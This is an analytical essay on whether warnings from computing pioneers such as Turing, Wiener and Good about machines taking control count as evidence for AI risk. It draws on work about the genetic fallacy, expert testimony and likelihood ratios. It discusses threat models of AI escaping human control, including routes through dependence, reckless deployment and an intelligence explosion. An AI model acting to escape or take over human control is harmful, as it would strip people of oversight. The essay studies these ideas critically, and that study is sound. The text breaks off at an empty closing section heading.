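# Whether early computing pioneers' worries count as evidence about AI risk

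## Who are the pioneers, and what are their worries quoted to prove?

Some founders of computing wrote that machines might come to surpass people and slip out of their control. Alan Turing wrote this in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965, long before any machine could produce a readable paragraph. Writers who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe often quote these founders. Those who doubt it quote other founders, chiefly Ada Lovelace and Arthur Samuel, who held that a machine does only what people tell it to do. Both sides rely on testimony, which means they treat a person's statement as a reason to believe what was stated.

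Here, a pioneer is someone who helped to found computing, cybernetics or AI before about 1970, including Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s. Politicians use the word more loosely. When Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak agreed in June 2023 to cooperate on AI safety, they invoked a warning from "the pioneers of artificial intelligence", a remark that Critch and Russell (2023) quote in the introduction to *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI. Those pioneers were living people who had signed a public statement the week before. The best known of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, developed the neural-network methods behind today's systems, and they speak about technology they have seen at work. Readers can also ask Hinton to clarify his view, which they can't do with Turing.

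### Seven founders

Turing (1912–1954) gave an exact mathematical definition of a computing machine. In 1936 he described a single machine that could do the work of any other, given suitable instructions, and proved that there are problems no computing machine can solve. He broke German ciphers during the war and then worked on early computers in London and Manchester. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. He made his remarks about machines taking control in 1951, in a lecture and a BBC radio talk on thinking machines.

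Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Norbert Wiener*, the IT History Society credits him with a formal account of feedback, the process by which a system uses its own results to correct itself. He published warnings about automatic machinery in books in 1948 and 1950 and in a 1960 article in *Science*.

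Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician and statistician, worked with Turing on the wartime ciphers, so the two knew each other's ideas. He coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), dates the idea to 1959 and the phrase to 1965.

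Claude Shannon (1916–2001) showed that electrical switches can carry out logic, founded the mathematical theory of information in 1948, and in 1950 published a method for programming a computer to play chess. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) built an early neural-network machine in 1951 and later co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. He wrote about machine intelligence from the 1950s into old age. Both men co-authored the 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) recounts that John McCarthy, another co-author, coined the field's name in that proposal.

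Samuel (1901–1990), an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved with practice, and described it in 1959. A year later he published a reply to Wiener, and Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer* presents him as the industry expert who countered the alarm. In 1843, Lovelace (1815–1852) published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Her notes include a worked procedure for the engine, which many historians count as the first published program.

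Of the seven, only Minsky lived into the period of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that led to today's systems. He died almost seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

### What counts as AI risk

AI risk here means the possibility that very capable machines escape human control with catastrophic results. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, describes the public debate in nearly the same terms. Much other writing defines the risk more broadly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses "doom" as a catch-all that includes people using AI to make weapons. Critch and Russell sort society-wide harms into six types, several of which can happen without a machine escaping human control.

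*The history of digital ethics* (2025) reproduces a 1950 passage in which Wiener feared that some person or group would use machines to tighten "their control over the rest of the race". He described the machines as "helpless by themselves". The passage is a serious warning about automation, but it concerns people dominating other people, so it is a mistake to cite it as early testimony about machines escaping human control.

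Most discussion of lost control assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at nearly every mental task. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) disputes this, arguing that people have long been able to lose some control to much weaker systems while keeping it at the levels that matter most. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe three routes to severe loss of control. Companies and armies may come to depend on automation so heavily that switching it off is no longer practical. Someone may deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Or automated AI research may move too fast for the people meant to supervise it, which is the route Good had in mind.

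People cite early computing pioneers on AI risk partly because many of the people who know most about it today have money or careers that depend on the answer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reports that many people took his post for a blunder or for "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Readers who cannot check the technical arguments have to decide whom to trust. Turing held no shares in an AI company, and he had thought as hard as anyone of his time about what computing machines can do in principle. The drawback is that he was describing machines that did not exist.

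### How present-day writers use them

Critch and Russell give a typical academic example. Near the start of their paper, they credit the writers Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920) with seeing the danger first. They then cite Turing for his talks of 1951, Wiener for his 1960 point about how hard it is to give a machine the purpose that people really want, and Good for the further threat of rapid self-improvement. This history appears under the heading of related work, where academics acknowledge their predecessors, and the paper's six-part taxonomy doesn't depend on it. But Critch and Russell write that the risk was "first recognized" in fiction, which subtly encourages readers to accept that the risk is real, because people can recognise only what exists.

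David Krueger, an AI researcher, used Turing for a different purpose in *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece in *New Scientist*. The piece begins with a White House press secretary laughing when asked whether everyone on Earth might die because of AI. Krueger then contrasts "AI pioneers such as Alan Turing", who expected machines to take control, with the many researchers today who play the danger down. Turing is the only pioneer he names there. He gives a cultural explanation for the change, arguing that after several rounds of hype and disappointment, researchers narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. He gives a reason to be afraid only after this, drawing an analogy with the species that humans drove to extinction by outcompeting them.

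Hendrycks and colleagues cite early pioneers and living researchers together. Their discussion of AI systems that carry out AI research begins with Turing's 1951 remark that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", followed by Good's intelligence explosion. The next sentence cites Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most-cited AI researchers and who consider such an explosion a credible risk. This presents five people, seventy years apart, as if they had been looking at the same thing. The argument that follows does not depend on Turing. They argue that if an AI system did research at 100 times human pace, its owners could run 10,000 copies, and that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

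Pioneers are also cited in the publicity around a document that does not mention them. In October 2025, more than 850 public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The press release, as given in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes only living people. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence declaration on extinction that Biden and Sunak had in mind in 2023, also relies on its signatories. But in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, Davies (2025) told Euronews readers that machines taking control is "the default outcome" and attributed this to a prediction by Turing. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the call, said much the same in an interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*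 (2025). He said Turing had "picked up on this in 1951" and had held that a new species of superintelligent robots would, by default, end up in charge.

In Muehlhauser's transcription, Turing wrote, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". The sentence does not mention a species or say that this would happen by default. The home page of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt work on the most powerful AI systems, prints it beside warnings from Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but replaces "At some stage therefore" with an ellipsis.

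### Three things a quotation might show

Writers who quote a pioneer may want to show that the risk is real, or only that a sensible person could worry about it, or that the worry is older than today's AI companies, which therefore cannot have invented it. A single line from Turing can serve all three purposes, which is much of its appeal. This also makes the inference hard to criticise, because a writer challenged on the claim that the risk is real can retreat to a weaker one.

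Stuart Russell, Critch's co-author, cites pioneers to make concern about AI respectable. In a set of lecture slides that answer common reasons for ignoring the problem, Russell responds to the complaint "You're just Luddites" by asking whether Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Elon Musk are Luddites. Two founders of the field and two rich technologists are an odd group to cite as authorities on machine behaviour, but they suit this purpose well because nobody can accuse any of them of hating machines. Steven Pemberton, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, makes a more personal use of Turing's name in *How AI will kill us* (Pemberton, 2025), which opens by telling the audience that his university tutor had been Turing's student.

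Quoting Turing shows fairly easily that the worry is respectable. He worked out what computers are, so if he took the risk seriously, doing so is not a sign of ignorance and shouldn't be laughed off. But respectable opinions are often false. The introduction by Hendrycks and colleagues contains an example. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, whose opinion on atoms was as respectable as anyone's, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the chain reaction. Rutherford denied that something could happen, while Turing warned that something might, but both were great scientists guessing about a technology that nobody had built.

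The claim that the worries are old answers a particular accusation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, and so escape regulation. The crudest version of the accusation is that the companies made the danger up. Good's account of the intelligence explosion is enough to refute that version, even if he was wrong or not serious, because he published it fifty years before OpenAI was founded.

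The reply can be made without citing the founders. PauseAI's *FAQ* begins its timeline in the early 2000s, with people such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, respond to the same charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to researchers without corporate incentives, themselves included, who gave warnings before the companies existed.

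Kayser-Bril's actual argument is harder to refute. He observes that an American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 leave societal collapse off their lists of AI risks, whereas by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the language of an open letter that company heads had signed. His claim is about who made the idea prominent, and companies could use an idea cynically in 2023 even if it dates from 1951. Only evidence about the companies' conduct, rather than about Turing, can settle that claim. A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter gathered some in late 2024, and found that among the current heads of the largest technology firms only Musk had said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. This is evidence against an industry-wide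 plot, but it is weaker evidence about the specialised AI companies, whose leaders had all spoken publicly of extinction. Their warnings have since become more forceful, and Veiga reports that the head of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down.

A quotation must meet much stricter conditions to show that the risk is real. A pioneer's warning makes the danger more likely only if he would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. So he must have meant roughly what the modern reader takes him to mean, and he must have had some grasp of how machines far more advanced than his own would behave. The people quoted must also not be a few worried people picked from a larger group who saw no problem. If Good took his worry from Turing, their warnings count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

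Burden and colleagues (2023), who share the concern about AI risk, write in *The Era of Global Risk* that most work before 2000 on human-level AI and on aligning it with human wishes was "extremely speculative". They cite Turing's admission in his 1950 paper that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. Those views were about whether machines could think, so the admission weakens his forecast that thinking machines would come more than it weakens his later claim about what would follow if they did.

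The pioneers' dates show that the worry is old, and their standing largely shows that it is respectable. The dispute worth having is whether their worry is evidence that the danger is more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a principle that would end this dispute. They write that whether executives profit from talking about danger has no bearing on "the facts about how smart machines would behave", and that people should examine the arguments instead of the speakers. They aim this at critics who dismiss a warning because of who gave it. Applied evenly, it would also stop anyone from believing a warning because Turing gave it.

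## Is it a fallacy to cite a founder's worry as evidence?

Logic textbooks have long taught students to examine arguments and ignore speakers. They list two errors that a writer who quotes Turing might be making. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. An appeal to authority is accepting a claim because an eminent person made it.

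The genetic fallacy has had a name since at least 1926, when the philosopher Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy*, accused the book of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant putting psychology in the place of logic. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the error in their 1934 textbook on logic and scientific method, and *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy* traces the term to them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later defined it using a distinction that Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, which includes how a physicist hits on a theorem, and the context of justification, which includes the facts that support the theorem. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) quotes Salmon's view that people commit the genetic fallacy when they treat something from the context of discovery as if it belonged to the context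 of justification.

### The charge at its strongest

Whether very capable machines will escape human control depends on how those machines work and what people do with them. Turing's opinion changes neither, so the machines of 2050 would be no safer if he had died in 1950, before he said anything about machines taking control. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) illustrates the general point. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head.

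Turing had nothing to gain from his worry, but that doesn't show he was right. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control even though it costs her campaign contributions. Voters may admire her courage, but they would be wrong to infer from it that she is right. Similarly, the fact that Turing owned no shares in an AI company removes one reason to discount his view without giving a reason to accept it.

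A harsher version of the charge relies on the record of experts in general. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) reports that the philosopher Moti Mizrahi collected studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Mizrahi concluded that it is fallacious to argue for a claim on the ground that an expert made it. Walton also cites the writer David Freedman, who reckoned that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals are wrong. If medical researchers do this badly when they can study patients directly, a mathematician thinking about machines that don't exist should presumably do worse.

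### When an origin is relevant

The charge of fallacy confuses what makes a claim true with what gives people reason to believe it. A witness's testimony does not make a defendant guilty, but juries consider it because an honest person with good eyesight who was standing nearby will probably describe what happened correctly. A claim's origin is relevant when it bears on reliability in this way.

Yudkowsky advises ignoring the speaker, but he has also argued that a claim's origin can matter. In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, he observes that people trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand the code that searches through possible games, even though they can't carry out the search themselves. His two positions are compatible if the origin of a claim matters mainly to people who can't check the argument for it.

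Klement describes several ways of reasoning from a belief's origin that are not fallacious. In the simplest, the fact itself caused the belief, as when someone believes a cat is on the mat because it is there and they see it. This can't apply to Turing's worry, since no machine had taken control of anything by 1951. In another, the belief came from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight. Countless checks have shown that eyesight is reliable in this way, but long-range forecasting about machines has no such record.

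A looser pattern suits Turing better, in which some other fact causes the belief and also makes it likely to be true. Turing knew from his 1936 work how much a single machine can do, and this knowledge plausibly led him to expect machines to match and then surpass people. If what he knew does make loss of control likely, a claim that needs defending, then his worry was a sign of the danger.

Readers rarely know what caused another person's belief, so they look for the best explanation of it. A defender of Turing's testimony has to hold that he worried because he understood something about machines. A critic can offer a rival explanation, such as that he had been reading Samuel Butler, whose satirical novel *Erewhon* he mentioned when he voiced the worry. On Klement's account, the critic commits no fallacy, because the defender brought up the causes of the belief first.

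### Questions to put to an expert

Walton treats an argument from expert opinion as defeasible, meaning that it gives a provisional reason to accept a claim, which new information can overturn. Its two premises are that a person is an expert in a subject and that the person asserts a claim within that subject. Walton attaches six critical questions to the argument. Asking any of them suspends the argument until its defender answers adequately, and each adequate answer strengthens it. Some of these questions are easier than others to answer in defense of Turing's remark about machines taking control.

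| Walton's question | Turing's 1951 remark |
|---|---|
| How credible is the person as an expert? | Highly credible on what computing machines can do |
| Is the claim within the person's field? | Only partly |
| What did the person assert? | That people should expect machines to take control "at some stage" |
| Is the person reliable as a source? | He had no money at stake, but he did have a case to make for thinking machines |
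| Do other experts agree? | Wiener and Good shared the worry, and Samuel rejected it |
| Does the assertion rest on evidence? | It rests on reasoning, with no advanced machine to observe |

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a harder situation, in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

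Interests are often the easiest of these to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. By this test Turing is a better witness than Samuel, whose employer sold computers, or the head of an AI company. He was not neutral, though, because around 1950 he was trying to persuade a doubtful public that machines could think, and a forecast that they will take control assumes that they will think very well.

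Turing's credentials are weaker evidence about AI risk than his fame suggests. Goldman takes a degree or professional title to show that established experts found someone competent in the methods and basic facts of their field. Turing's credentials show this for mathematics, but no institution in 1951 could have tested anyone's knowledge of how machines cleverer than people would behave. Walton warns of a halo effect, in which people defer to an eminent person and feel presumptuous asking the obvious questions.

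A layperson who can't judge an expert's premises can still sometimes see which side answers objections and which side ignores them. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise, though he warns that a practised debater can fake it. Turing does well on this test in his 1950 paper, where he replies to nine objections to the idea of thinking machines, including Lovelace's. His remarks about control, which AI risk writers most want to cite, run to a few sentences, and he doesn't defend them against a similar list of objections.

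Goldman thinks a past record may be the best evidence of the five. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust on the next one. Turing's claim about control cannot yet be checked in this way, so any record he has must come from his other forecasts.

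Not everyone accepts that laypeople can do this kind of checking. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Goldman sets out to answer, held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up the problem Goldman posed. Goldman claims only that a layperson can sometimes have good reasons for trusting one expert over another.

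### What was Turing an expert in?

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) studies experts in one field who pass confident judgement in another. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that enormous doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect.

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Expertise is relative to a field and a time. Newton was an expert in the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken. Turing was just as clearly an expert in the computing of his day, and later discoveries don't change that.

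Predicting what would happen to a society that built machines cleverer than its members takes more than knowledge of computing. Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. Why the dinosaurs died out is one such question, since it needs palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether people would lose control of the machines is another. The answer depends on what the machines can do, but also on whether companies and governments would keep running a machine that frightened them, and how quickly the people in charge would notice a problem. Turing had no special knowledge of companies or governments.

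Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter alone, or the trespasser's skills carry over. Pioneers have some claim to the first, because nobody in 1951 was studying machine takeover as a subject, although historians and economists knew a fair amount about how new machinery shifts power. No pioneer could claim that his evidence settled the matter. The third defence remains, and Ballantyne describes an experiment that helps show how far skills carry over.

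In a 1941 Cincinnati repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, which appeared to be somewhere it wasn't because water bends light. When the researchers changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it again than the others. Their knowledge carried over because the same principle held at both depths. Turing's theory of computation holds for every digital computer, including those that run today's AI systems, so his view that such machines are not confined to a short list of tasks carries over very well. But his theory doesn't cover what people will do when they own such a machine. Ballantyne expects most attempts to carry skills into another field to run into trouble that the people making them overlook.

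Experts can stay inside their own field by making a conditional claim, one about what would follow if something else were true. Ballantyne allows this. A philosopher who knows no neuroscience may say that a certain conclusion about free will follows if neuroscientists establish a particular finding. Pioneers often spoke conditionally too, about what would happen once machines could think, but this protects them less than it protects the philosopher. The philosopher's expertise covers the conclusion, while Turing's covered the condition, whether machines could out-think people, and not the conclusion about who would then be in charge.

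Wiener's 1960 warning about purposes is better expert testimony than Turing's remarks on control. It is a claim about how a goal-directed system behaves when its goal is slightly wrong, and the control of such systems was Wiener's own subject.

Turing's defenders can fairly answer that probably nobody in 1951 was better placed than he was, but this proves little under Goldman's definition of an expert. An expert must possess a substantial body of truths about a subject, not just be somewhat less wrong than everyone else. Turing was exceptionally well informed, but nobody at the time was an expert on controlling machines.

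### What one witness is worth

An outsider's opinion can still be evidence. The standard measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that a pioneer would worry if a claim about AI risk is true, divided by the probability of the same worry if the claim is false.

Turing and Good used this measure to break German naval ciphers. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, and that Turing spoke of the "factor in favour of a hypothesis", the number by which evidence multiplies the odds. For simple hypotheses, that factor is the likelihood ratio. Turing used its logarithm so that the clerks could add scores instead of multiplying. He named the unit the ban, after Banbury, where the scoring sheets were printed, and a tenth of a ban was a deciban.

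Good developed the idea for the rest of his career under the name "weight of evidence", a phrase the philosopher C. S. Peirce had used in 1878. Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge independently arrived at the same definition in 1961, as Good notes in his 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*. So three of the pioneers whom people now cite on AI risk had worked on the mathematics of how strongly a piece of evidence, such as a citation of their worries, supports a claim.

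The rule is short:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pioneer would have voiced a worry with probability 0.6 if the risk were serious and 0.4 if it were not. The second figure is high because imaginative people worry about many things that never happen, and because alarming talk gets attention for a new subject. The worry is then 1.5 times as likely (0.6 divided by 0.4) if the risk is serious. A reader who starts by giving serious risk a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of one in seven, about 14%.

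A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is a little under two decibans, the unit Turing used for weight of evidence. I. J. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can detect. On these numbers, a pioneer's worry is noticeable evidence, but far too weak to settle the question.

The result depends only on the ratio. A pioneer who would have worried either way has a ratio of 1, which leaves the reader's estimate at 10%. A hard-headed one, who would have worried with probability 0.6 if the risk were serious and only 0.1 if it were not, has a ratio of 6, which raises the estimate to 40%. To give a pioneer's warning a lot of weight, someone should therefore show that he was hard to alarm. Showing that he was a genius helps less, unless his genius made false alarms less likely. Both probabilities can be tiny without changing the result, since 0.03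 and 0.02 also give a ratio of 1.5. Good made a similar point about trials, where it is easier to judge how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than to estimate either probability.

Anyone who counts Turing's worry as evidence also has to count the lack of worry of a pioneer who thought about the question. Using the same numbers, that lack of worry has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 to 0.6, which lowers the reader's estimate from 10% to about 7%.

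The arithmetic also provides a reply to Mizrahi. If an expert is right 55% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, the ratio is 0.55 to 0.45, or about 1.2, and the expert's endorsement raises the claim's probability from 10% to 12%. This is weak evidence, and giving it a small weight is not a fallacy. It would be a fallacy to move from 10% to 90% because the expert was Turing. Goldman uses the same ratio to work out how much a second witness adds to the first. The second adds nothing if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true.

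### Dismissing a worry because of its source

People also commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of its source, and some sources of the worry about AI are easy to mock. Butler was a satirist, Čapek wrote a play about robots, and many of the people who took up the subject after 2000 belonged to small internet communities with unusual habits. In 1941 C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Lewis wrote that a man who thinks he has a large bank balance may be thinking wishfully, but that the only way to find out is to check the accounts.

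The investor Marc Andreessen provides a real example in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He traces the fear that AI will kill everyone to the myth of Prometheus, then to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. Later he compares people who worry about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult and concludes that their extreme beliefs should not determine the law. He does give one argument about the machines themselves, which is that AI is not alive and so has no goals of its own. Neither the origins of the fear nor the comparison to a cult makes that argument stronger or weaker.

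Klement explains why this kind of dismissal seldom works. A critic who argues from a belief's origin that it is probably false must show that its source is wrong more often than chance. Such sources are rare. A magic eight-ball is unreliable, yet it answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. Novels are a poor guide to the future because novelists choose their plots for the sake of the story, but that doesn't ensure that what they imagine will fail to happen. H. G. Wells, for example, put atomic bombs into a novel nearly twenty years before Rutherford's remark about moonshine.

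Questioning where a belief came from can be legitimate, as Walton explains with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. Someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. Then she learns that a red light is shining on it. She no longer has a reason to think the object is red, though she hasn't gained a reason to think it is some other colour. If Turing merely repeated an idea from *Erewhon*, that weakens his testimony in the same way. It moves the likelihood ratio of his testimony down towards 1, and the reader in the worked example from 14% back towards the 10% where he started. To go below 10%, the reader would need evidence that the machines will be safe.

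## Did the pioneers mean what the quotations suggest?

A pioneer's worry can count as evidence only if the pioneer was actually worried. Among the founders whom writers quote as foreseeing trouble, Turing made his remarks with some humour, Good began his best-known paper on the subject by urging people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and Shannon said he was on the machines' side.

### What Turing said in 1951

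In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast five talks on automatic calculating machines by leading figures in British computing. They aired on the Third Programme, a highbrow radio service that drew an estimated 90,000 listeners per broadcast. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) found repeated reassurances in the surviving transcripts that the new machines were not the "electronic brains" of the newspapers. The first speaker, the mathematician Douglas Hartree, said that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

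Turing took the other side in the third talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May. He spent most of it arguing that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Towards the end he discussed why so many people disliked this idea. If a machine could think, he said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

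Turing added that pigs or rats might also supersede people in theory, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He said "this new danger is much closer", and called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Turing gave his other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), to the '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Each week a guest spoke and a panel responded. The panel's regular members included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and knew his manner. It is unclear whether this talk was broadcast. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, a website by his biographer Andrew Hodges, mentions only two Turing broadcasts, the May talk and a discussion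 in 1952, and lists the *Heretical Theory* separately as a lecture.

In the lecture, Turing argues against the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He devotes nearly all of it to how a machine might learn, with a schoolmaster to teach it and an index of what it had tried and how that had turned out. He waits until the end to ask his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines are possible, and to consider what would follow from building them. He expects opposition from religious people and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He says the intellectuals would probably be wrong about this, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

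The passage that people quote comes next. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, people would therefore have to expect the machines to take control, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

In the English of Turing's day, "we should have to expect" meant "we would have to expect". His sentence is conditional on the assumption he had just asked his listeners to make. Someone who reads it alone on a campaign website will probably take it as a flat forecast or as advice.

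The other detail is the reference to Butler's *Erewhon*, in which a scholar warns that people are coming to depend on machines so completely that they will end up as the machines' servants. The machines will "rule us with a rod of iron", he writes, but "they will not eat us", because they will need people to look after them. If Turing meant the comparison exactly, he was describing a takeover in which people survive as servants. Many would call that loss of control a catastrophe, but present-day writers who quote him usually have extinction in mind.

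### Was Turing joking?

Before Turing's 1951 broadcast, people were already asking whether he meant what he said. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. He thought they might even write sonnets, though "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously". No recording of the 1951 broadcast survives, so scholars who disagree about how serious he was can't check his tone of voice.

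Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings as *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". But in his next sentence he credits Turing with a "profound grasp" of what computers could become, at a time when the only ones in existence were tiny. He does not say that Turing was insincere, and the imagery seems corny partly because of decades of films that Turing never saw.

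In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes newspapers of the 1940s warning readers that "the controlled monster" could become "the monster in control". She thinks Turing responded to this panic with "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge", and that he was following Butler, who, in her view, was ridiculing opponents of the machine age.

*Erewhon* is weak support for this, because readers have never agreed on Butler's target. Many took the chapters on machines as an attack on Darwin's theory of evolution, a reading Butler denied in a preface to the second edition. Proudfoot also follows Turing's remark in the broadcast about when the danger might arrive with his sentence about control from the lecture, as if he had said one straight after the other.

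*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press blog post, similarly presents the line about the pig and the rat as ironic, arguing that Turing signalled irony by citing *Erewhon*. But he cited it in the other talk. The post also stops quoting just before "But this new danger is much closer", and later reports that Turing thought the prospect "remote" without adding "but not astronomically remote". In the full passage, the comparison with pigs makes the machines look more dangerous. Turing's point is that people can safely ignore the pigs because, unlike machines, pigs aren't improving.

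In his 1950 paper, Turing mocked the objection that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines can't think. He called it "heads in the sand" and replied that anyone who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and might look for it in the transmigration of souls. He was mocking people who conclude that something can't happen because it would be horrible, which doesn't imply that it wouldn't be horrible. He had the same target in the 1951 broadcast, where he observed that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human ability that no machine could ever imitate, and said that he could offer no such comfort.

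Bernardo Gonçalves, who studies the history and philosophy of AI, agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he had a serious point. He reads Turing as satirising intellectuals who guarded their own position, and as partly welcoming machines that would reduce them to ordinary people. There is good evidence for this. In a 1947 lecture Turing said that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might themselves be replaced by the computer, and might protect their jobs with "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people are unwilling to admit the possibility of rivals partly because "they have more to lose". Gonçalves finds the same idea in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951, so it is hard to treat the 1951 remarks as a throwaway joke. His reading also explains why Turing suddenly turns to intellectuals and their jobs in a lecture on machine learning.

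This reading fits the crucial sentences less well. Turing said that people would feel humbled "as a species", which includes many more people than the professors. Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped that machines, each taught by an individual owner, would help to distribute power more widely. But in the passage about control, power goes to the machines. At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing did hope that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he could have hoped for this without wanting machines to rule people.

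Turing's 1951 claim about control is best read as a serious conditional forecast, though he enjoyed teasing his audience. His friend Denis Williams recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". But Turing could tell readers when he was not offering a real argument. In the 1950 paper, he compares the mind to an atomic pile and then to an onion, and admits that these comparisons are not convincing arguments but "recitations tending to produce belief". He gave no such disclaimer in 1951, when he introduced the claim about control with "therefore".

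It is harder to establish how worried Turing was. "Something which can give us anxiety" is a very mild warning, and he did not ask anyone to slow down or take precautions in either talk. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a survey of a decade of BBC talks on mechanical intelligence, the historian Jones (2016) discusses Turing's broadcast at length but names Wiener as the only broadcaster he knows of who recognised that the new computers might raise social issues. So Jones, who had studied Turing's script closely, did not treat it as a warning to society. Turing's testimony is therefore stronger evidence that machines could overtake people than that the result would be a disaster.

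### Good's intelligence explosion

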